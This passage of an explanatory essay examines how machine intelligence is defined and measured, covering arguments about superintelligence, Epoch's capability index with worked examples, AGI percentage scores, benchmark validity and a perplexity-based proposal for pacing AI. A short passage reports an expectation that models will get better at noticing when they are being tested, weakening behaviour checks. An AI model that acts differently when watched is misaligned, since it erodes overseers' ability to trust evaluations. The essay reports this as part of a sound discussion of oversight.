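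A more practical danger is that people will change the list to suit the result. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that people once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, then decided it was insufficient once machines achieved it. Enthusiasts can do the opposite and lose interest in whatever machines do badly. Anyone using the definition as a test should therefore list the domains beforehand.

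They should also specify which humans the machine has to beat. No person is the best in the world at more than a few things, so a machine that beat each individual overall might still lose to a different specialist in every domain. Bostrom initially wrote of "the best human brains in practically every field", which suggests that the machine has to beat the specialists.

### No ladder

Kelly (2017) makes the best-known objection to this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. People imagine a ladder with small animals at the bottom, humans higher up and machines climbing past them, much as they once pictured evolution rising from fish to people. Biologists have given up the evolutionary ladder. Every living species is the product of about three billion years of successful reproduction,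 so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human, and an accurate chart of evolution is a disk with all living species around its edge.

Kelly lists eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has evidence for ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it also has other abilities that are much weaker than ours. He thinks a mind is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which can't simply be turned up like the volume on a radio. Human intelligence is one such mixture, which evolved to keep one species alive, and isn't a general kind of intelligence.

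Kelly also argues from engineering that designers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly likewise expects some artificial minds to be better than people at many kinds of thinking, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He would call such minds extra-human instead of superhuman.

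Kelly's argument against the ladder is convincing. It also shows that many questions of the form "which is smarter?" have no answer, because each animal on his list may be incomparable with most of the others. But "smarter than humans" would be meaningless only if every pair of minds were incomparable. Kelly himself must think the phrase makes sense, because his prediction would be wrong if one entity did everything we do better than we do it.

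His argument from trade-offs about what engineers can build is weaker than it looks. A trade-off limits what they can do with a given budget and technology. A modern family car is faster, safer and more economical than one from 1920, even though its designers had to trade speed against economy. A general machine may also lose to every specialised machine and still beat people. Stockfish is so far ahead of Carlsen that a general-purpose program could be hundreds of rating points weaker than Stockfish and still be better than him. It could also run Stockfish when somebody wants a game. Adding a specialised ability this way is harder with muscles and wheels, which is one reason to doubt the comparison with physical machines.

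Kelly also asks why we assume that the limits of intelligence are far above us, when humans might already be near the maximum. Humans were not near the maximum in chess, but whether they are near it in other domains has to be examined separately for each domain.

### Conceding the point

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answer this kind of objection on the book's website. Their page, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, begins with "No." They agree that intelligence is complicated, that more computing hardware may not always make an AI smarter, and that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. They deny that any of this offers protection. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees.

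Humans do not outperform chimpanzees at every cognitive task. One commenter on a forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, bets that a chimpanzee would beat an athletic man at planning a path through the trees and judging which branches to avoid, a task that matters to chimpanzees. Yet humans decide whether the forests chimpanzees live in survive. A large lead in some abilities, such as planning together and making tools, was enough to give one species power over the other. So a machine might not need to be better than us at everything to be dangerous.

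This analogy shows that a decisive gap can exist between two minds that nobody can place on one scale, but it is not evidence that engineers will create such a gap between machines and people. That claim needs an argument about how AI will develop.

### A substitute for intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good made the most famous such argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that the argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that different systems can be compared by it, and then rebuilds the argument without either assumption.

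He replaces intelligence with two cognitive capacities, G and H. The argument needs three things:

1. G amplifies itself. An increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. G is correlated with H, a capacity that people care about, so that a large enough increase in G will always produce a certain small increase in H.

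If all three hold and nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop, G will explode and H will rise with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Nobody has to decide whether either counts as "intelligence". Some choices of H make the argument more plausible than others. For example, the capacity to do science is a better candidate than the capacity to be happy.

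The correlation is a serious problem, since abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Chalmers answers that the correlation need not hold for all possible systems, only for one type that people or machines can go on building. He adds that a system with a lot of G need not have H itself, as long as it can create systems that do. For example, a program that is hopeless at chess but excellent at programming could write a chess engine.

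The argument depends mostly on the first condition. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, G reaches about 117 times its starting value after fifty improvements. Chalmers mentions that the gains might instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, in which case G levels off only about 21 per cent above its starting value. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do not adequately support their assumptions about growth.

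These percentages also depend on how G is measured, because "ten per cent more G" makes sense only on a ratio scale. Chalmers admits that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure for which it fails. For example, if G goes from 100 to 110 to 121, it grows by 10 per cent each time, but the logarithms of these numbers are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, which grow by only about 2 per cent at first and then by less and less. Whether this is an explosion therefore depends on the scale. But each system is ahead of the previous one on either scale, and H has units of its own, such as the number of open problems solved in a year. Chalmers's substitute works well for saying what people might be worried about, but it does not measure how fast intelligence would grow.

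Chalmers's own definition of superintelligence has a similar weakness. He requires a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two distances requires more than a ranking. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it compares performance one domain at a time.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Kelly that there is no ladder of intelligence. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", far above people in some ways and far below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no human has, sometimes within a single domain.

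They argue that anyone who wanted a single score would have to divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type and combine the results. This might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave a very different answer. They doubt that even humans have a real general factor behind their scores, which might have avoided this problem in the human case.

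Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can fail in strange ways. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the program then confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. So neither a ridiculous mistake nor a brilliant result on an IQ test shows how capable a system is overall.

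Schneider warns that people who expect machines to become just like us before they surpass us may be surprised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, expecting people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. They therefore think an uneven "hyperintelligence" is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything.

That prediction does not follow from the unevenness. The forum post against intelligence-scale graphs used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its example, a Google model that could write computer code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when its user had asked for exactly 269. OpenAI released a model the next day, and a commenter said it got the task right. Another commenter asked how long it would be before AI was far better than human experts even at its weaker tasks, and better by a still wider margin at its stronger ones.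 The post's author replied that a one-dimensional scale would be a poor description even then. Both can be right, because a system's abilities could be very uneven and still exceed people's on all those tasks.

### When nobody can keep score

Dominance requires a way to decide who did better at each task. In chess the rules decide, but in many domains the only judges are people, who may be worse at the task than the machine they are judging.

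Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines someone in 1970 who wants to evaluate chess programs and asks grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked until the late 1990s, when it would have started to fail because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, their grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster who loses every game can't easily tell whether the program is slightly or vastly better. People can measure the difference because programs play one another, but most domains have no such contest.

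In medicine, grading programs against doctors' judgments can give the better program a lower score. Suppose 100 patients have scans, 20 of them have cancer, and a panel of doctors can see it in only 15. If the panel's verdicts are the answer key, a program that copies them scores 100 out of 100. A program that detects all 20 cancers scores 95, because its five extra findings are marked as false alarms. Checking which patients developed cancer later would reveal the error, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother.

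Treatment is harder still, because if a program recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous, they will refuse to prescribe it and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A clinical trial could settle the question, but only if the doctors who approve trials take the suggestion seriously.

Even an objective outcome may not show how far ahead a machine is. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents, but they have to obey the speed limit, so their record doesn't show whether they could also drive safely at twice the speed. In mathematics contests, the best people and the best programs may both get perfect scores, which makes them look equal. Unsolved problems provide a harder test, and there are always more of them. A computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no human could have found it, just as a judge can tell who won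 a chess game without playing as well as the winner.

Policy advice is much harder to judge than chess or proofs. Suppose a government asks a machine and a group of economists how to reform its pensions, and they recommend different plans. The government can adopt only one, so nobody will see what the other would have done. The results take decades to appear, and by then wars, recessions and later governments will have affected them too. People may also disagree about whether higher pensions or lower taxes count as success. An evaluator could ask both sides for dated predictions and check those, but this would test their forecasting and not their judgement about what to aim for.

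In such domains, part of step 3 still holds. A machine may exceed the best human advisers, but nobody may be able to show it. The government would have to choose the plan that sounded more convincing, and a machine that had become more persuasive but no wiser would also pass that test.

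## Capability indices: many AI tests, one number

Dominance can show that one system is ahead of another, but not by how much, and people who follow AI mostly want to know how fast it is improving. They usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, because early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100 per cent, and scores at either end hardly separate one model from another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

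In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's capability index, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Epoch built the index without first defining intelligence or the "general capability" it is supposed to capture.

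### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, the family of statistical models to which Rasch's model of mental tests belongs. Epoch treats each benchmark as if it were one long question, and assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. As with Rasch's questions, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Rasch's model has no α because it assumes that every question has the same slope.

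Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists enough results to try this out on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students:

1. DeepSeek-V3, with an index value of 132.39, scored 16 per cent. A version of GPT-5 mini, with 144.11, scored 87 per cent.
2. Undoing the logistic function turns a score s into ln(s / (1 − s)), which gives −1.66 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.90 for GPT-5 mini.
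3. The models are 11.72 index points apart, and these two figures are 3.56 apart. So α = 3.56 / 11.72, or about 0.304.
4. A model would score 50 per cent at an index value of 132.39 + 1.66 / 0.304, which makes the difficulty about 137.85.
5. GPT-4.1 has an index value of 136.25. The formula predicts σ(0.304 × (136.25 − 137.85)), or 38 per cent, and GPT-4.1 did score 38 per cent.

The fit is sometimes worse than this. Grok 3 and one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have an index value of 138.07, but Grok 3 scored 56 per cent on the mock AIME and Claude scored 36 per cent.

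Epoch has to estimate the index values that this example takes as given. It looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all its results. When Epoch published that list, it had 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 5,733 it would have if every model had taken every test. The gaps matter less than one might expect. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but Epoch can compare them through models from the years between, which have taken some of the same tests as each.

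As with chess ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Doubling them all and halving every slope doesn't either. Epoch therefore had to fix two points on the scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5. Other models' scores can still change, because Epoch refits everything when it adds results. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from an initial 166 to 169 by November.

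### What ten points mean

According to Epoch, the scale is linear, and in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Three models almost exactly ten points apart show how this works in practice. FrontierMath is a much harder set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Index | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% | 1% |
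| Grok-3 mini (high setting) | 140 | 78% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | 150 | 87% | 25% |

Nearly all the improvement on the mock AIME came between index scores of 130 and 140, while most of the improvement on FrontierMath came between 140 and 150. These two steps are equal only in the sense that fitting the logistic formula to all the results together gives a ten-point difference for each. Neither benchmark alone could show that they are equal.

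A ten-point lead is large and does allow predictions, but its effect depends on the task. With the slope calculated above, it multiplies a model's odds of solving a mock AIME problem by about 21, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of success to 95 per cent. On a benchmark with half that slope, it would multiply the odds by less than five, raising a 50 per cent chance to 82 per cent.

A higher index does not mean that a model is better at everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, at 164 to 167. Epoch has since begun to publish the probability that one model is more capable than another, and Bogaart and colleagues put it at 99 per cent for Astra over Fable 5.1. That probability refers to the combined index, so a company that wants a model for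 programming might still prefer Fable 5.1.

There is also no agreed way to place people on the index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds human results to the data and tries four skills instead of one, but calls putting humans and AIs on one axis "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a benchmark's difficulty depends on who is taking it. IQ tests have the same problem of measurement invariance when they are given to machines. As a result, nobody can say at what value on the index superintelligence begins.

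### The problem with the vertical axis

A graph of the index since 2024 rises steadily, while a graph of time horizons, from the research organisation METR, curves sharply upward. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the two graphs show much the same progress on different vertical scales.

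Suppose that the best model starts at 130 and gains exactly 14 points a year. Three people plot this, and each uses a different scale:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 |
| A scale that doubles every 5 index points | 1 | 7 | 49 | 338 |
| Square root of the points gained | 0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

Progress is steady in the top row, accelerates sharply in the middle row and slows in the bottom row. The models are in the same order in all three rows, so if the index were only ordinal, all three would be equally good.

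Epoch would answer that the index is more than ordinal, because only certain intervals fit the logistic formula. This is true, but the same fit is available on the middle scale. Call a model's capability on that scale x and a benchmark's difficulty d, and replace Epoch's formula with:

odds of success = (x / d)^k

where k is the benchmark's slope in a new form. For any model and benchmark, this gives exactly the same prediction as Epoch's formula. In the worked example, GPT-4.1 comes out at 38 per cent either way. No benchmark result could ever favour one formula over the other, yet on one of them AI has improved steadily and on the other it has exploded. The logistic assumption gives the index equal intervals only if people have already decided that capability should work by differences and not by ratios.

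Physicists had a similar choice between temperature scales. Kelvin's 1848 scale was in effect a logarithm of his 1854 scale, so both ranked objects from cold to hot in the same order. The later scale kept the gas laws simple, which was a good reason to prefer it. Nobody has yet found similar laws for the capability index.

The formula's shape is a further assumption. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about as well and give somewhat different intervals, and Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists the choice of curve among its caveats, along with the possibility that tests measure more than one ability. The chapter suggests that Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement, which psychologists have found hard to apply, may be easier to apply to AI. Its conditions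 concern probabilities of success, and a tester can observe those directly by asking an AI the same question a thousand times and wiping its memory each time, which isn't possible with a person, who would remember the question.

Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the models. Bogaart and colleagues note that the index has risen faster since late 2024, when AI companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. The acceleration may well be real, but at about that time test makers were also producing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit these models. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, that shift accounts for some of the faster rise.

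Treating time horizons as the true measure of capability leads to odd results too. METR estimated a time horizon of about 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, one small upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined. Few people believe that, but their disbelief rests on an intuition about the size of the gap between the models, which no measurement has confirmed.

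The index is still good evidence of how models rank when the gaps between them are large, and Epoch can test its forecasts about benchmark scores. The claim that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend is a testable claim about scores. It means that the model did better on the tests than an extension of the trend line would have predicted, which does not show that intelligence itself grew faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, describes it as "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

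### A percentage of a person

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they express progress towards it as a percentage. To make the definition testable, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score.

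| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Unlike the Epoch index, this measure has an end point, 100 per cent. It also shows a system's score for each ability. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent could still be crippled by a kind of amnesia.

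The total depends on the weights. If knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning counted for 15 per cent each and the other six abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 68. If those four counted for only 5 per cent each, it would score 46. Multiplying the ability scores instead of adding them, on the theory that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, would give GPT-5 zero. Equal weights are easy to explain, but there is no evidence that working memory matters exactly as much as hearing. However, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

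The total is also a poor guide to how long it will take to reach 100 per cent. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models gained 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years. But ten of those points are for long-term memory storage, where the models had gained nothing. One invention might bring all ten at once, or nobody might find it for a decade. The scale also can't measure superintelligence, because 100 per cent represents a well-educated adult and a machine that improved beyond that level would still score 100.

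### "80 per cent" of the way

In late summer 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported a simpler percentage. According to its article *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year"), an OpenAI executive said the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI. The company expected to have an AGI system internally before the end of 2026. The remark appears to come from *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which *Time* published on 26 August and based on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders.

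Measuring a distance requires a scale with meaningful intervals, and it is hard to tell what the executive's 80 per cent is a percentage of. It can't be time, because OpenAI was almost eleven years old, and if that were 80 per cent of the time needed, the rest would take until 2029, not December. It might be a share of the research problems that must be solved, but nobody knows how many there are until they have solved them all, and the last may be the hardest. It might be a share of human abilities, as in the score of Hendrycks and colleagues, but then somebody would have to publish the tests.

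Measuring the distance to AGI also requires an end point. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough to recognise an obvious case, but it does not set a score, and people could argue for years about "most" and "outperform". Finally, the scale has to be connected to the abilities that matter. If a company is 80 per cent of the way to AGI, the figure alone does not show whether its models can do 80 per cent of the work in an office, every job 80 per cent as well as a person, or nothing in particular until the last 20 per cent is finished.

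So the remark fails all three requirements as a measurement. It may still honestly reflect the confidence of people who know what is in their laboratory, though they also have a reason to impress investors. The accompanying forecast is more useful than the percentage because a date can turn out to be wrong, but only if OpenAI decides beforehand what would count as AGI.

### Do the tests measure what they are meant to?

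An index built from benchmarks can be no more valid than the benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the articles defined the ability they set out to test, but about half of those definitions were contested, as with "reasoning" or "safety". Only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported leads could have been due to chance.

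Real work is the obvious outside check on benchmark scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the marks. Hong and colleagues suggest that models can do better on benchmarks than on real work because test makers mostly calibrate benchmarks against earlier models rather than people, because they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train their models for the test.

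Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. But on Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

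A gap of 17 points between models that the index cannot distinguish is a serious concern for anyone choosing between them. It is weaker evidence against the index as a whole, because the tasks come from one small employer and every model compared was among the best available. Testing such a narrow range of models can make the scores look less predictive than they are, as can happen when researchers check job tests only on people already hired. If Hong had included GPT-4, whose index value is about 126, the index would very probably have predicted its rank.

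The two rounds also allow a rough comparison over time. Anthropic's average rose from 65 per cent with Fable 5.1 to 82 per cent with Fable 5.2. OpenAI's stayed at 65 per cent, although its index value had risen by about five points. If the grading was equally strict in both rounds, a gain on the index can bring a large improvement at work or no noticeable one.

### Generality without intelligence

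Some researchers would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure only how widely a system succeeds. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of machine intelligence rest on three separate assumptions:

- **Generality**: a system should do well across many tasks.
- **Stability**: there is a fixed set of tasks that represents intelligence.
- **Realism**: intelligence is a real property that explains success on the tasks.

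They think only generality is worth keeping. Their evidence is that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles do not reliably do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. A defender of the puzzles could reply, as Terman did about streetcar drivers, that popularity with voters is the wrong criterion for intelligence, but would then have to name a better one.

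Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports. The second picks handball and badminton as the sports that count, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and finds that what helps in one sport gets in the way in another. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a common cause. It isn't evidence that language models lack a common cause, because the conflict between the sports was written into the example.

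In their formal version, a model's generality is its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, Q. They add that an average is not enough, because one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest, and both may have the same average. So they arrange tasks by difficulty, h, plot the success rate ψ(h), and calculate how widely the successes spread around their mean difficulty h̄:

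S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality Γ = 1 / S

A small spread is meant to show that a system handles everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at anything harder, but the measure also favors weaker systems. Suppose that system A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and system B does the same up to difficulty 10. For a system that stops at L, the integral is L³/12. This gives A a generality of about 3.5 and B about 0.11, although B can do everything A can and more. Γ therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can solve, so the question of how to measure capability remains.

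A claim that a model succeeds at 90 per cent of a stated collection of office tasks is clearer than a claim that it is "intelligent", and someone can check it without a theory of mind. Dhar and colleagues also extend a result from learning theory, by which testing on n related tasks instead of one shrinks the uncertainty about new tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would reduce it to about a tenth. This works only if the new tasks come from the same distribution, Q, as the tested ones. Somebody has to choose Q, as with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula.

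### Who chooses the tests

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, "economically valuable", unsaturated and widely used. A statistical model sets their weights automatically, giving more influence to the benchmarks that best distinguish between AI models. But it can only weight the benchmarks in the collection. If half of them concerned programming and none concerned caring for patients, "general capability" would be skewed towards programming, and no statistical method could correct this without information about what was missing.

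In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about how they chose what to test. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and AI research. Other test makers chose domains by their share of the economy, which Kan and colleagues consider a mistake. They want the domains where the best models will have the most impact, so they left out government and real estate. People who work in government might disagree, and more data would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what is worth doing well.

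Once Kan and colleagues have chosen their domains, whether a chip design works is a matter of fact, so the results are not arbitrary. But the conclusion can depend on which domains are chosen. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, despite being poor at software engineering. It was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's office tasks but roughly level with it on the index. In this case, nobody can say which model is more capable without first saying what the model is for. A government that set a limit on AI in index points would also be adopting Epoch's choice of tests.

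## Perplexity: a proposed yardstick for limiting AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a yardstick for the pace of AI. It requires no collection of benchmarks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September for AI companies to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that nobody had yet said how to measure the pace.

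### Scoring a guess

In pretraining, engineers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They can then test it on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. With invented probabilities:

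| Next token | Probability, p | −ln p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| chocolate | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| **Average** | | **1.00** | **1.44** |

The average in the third column is the **pretraining loss**, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the perplexity is about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

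The last column shows why better prediction is equivalent to better compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the most efficient code spends about −log₂ p bits on a token of probability p. Two people with copies of the same model can use it to send each other short messages:

1. Before each token, both run the model and get the same list of probabilities.
2. By a fixed rule, they give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones.
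3. The sender transmits the code for the token that really comes next.
4. The receiver looks it up, and both go on to the following token.

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits per token. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens fit into about 1.43 million bits. At 0.76, they fit into about 1.10 million, which is 23 per cent fewer.

Any pattern the model has learned saves bits. After "17 × 24 =", the right answer takes few bits to send only if the model can multiply or has seen the problem before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a lot of data. Hutter's AIXI relies on a similar connection between compression and intelligence, since it gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions.

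### The proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which its engineers keep out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company had tracked the score in private since at least 2019. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, which convert as follows:

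| | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| Model that began to produce major new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.98 to 1.01 |

In the last row the model would be about as uncertain of each token as of a coin toss, but that point has no special importance in any theory. Pachocki got the range by extrapolating from recent progress. He wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He also expected models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, and current methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable.

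He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers would then agree on a second limit, and so on.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and they argued that a cautious company falls behind without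 shared rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That complaint is fair until the companies agree on a number and a milestone.

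Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It is better than an IQ in one respect, because it does not depend on a reference population and can keep falling after a model has beaten everyone. But for the same reason, the scale has no human level marked on it, although the limits are supposed to be relative to people. Testers could set one by asking programmers to guess OpenAI's code one token at a time, but nobody writes programs that way, so a model might guess better than all of them and still write worse software.

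### Models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

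The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Companies use this stage to teach models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
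|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | all three nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

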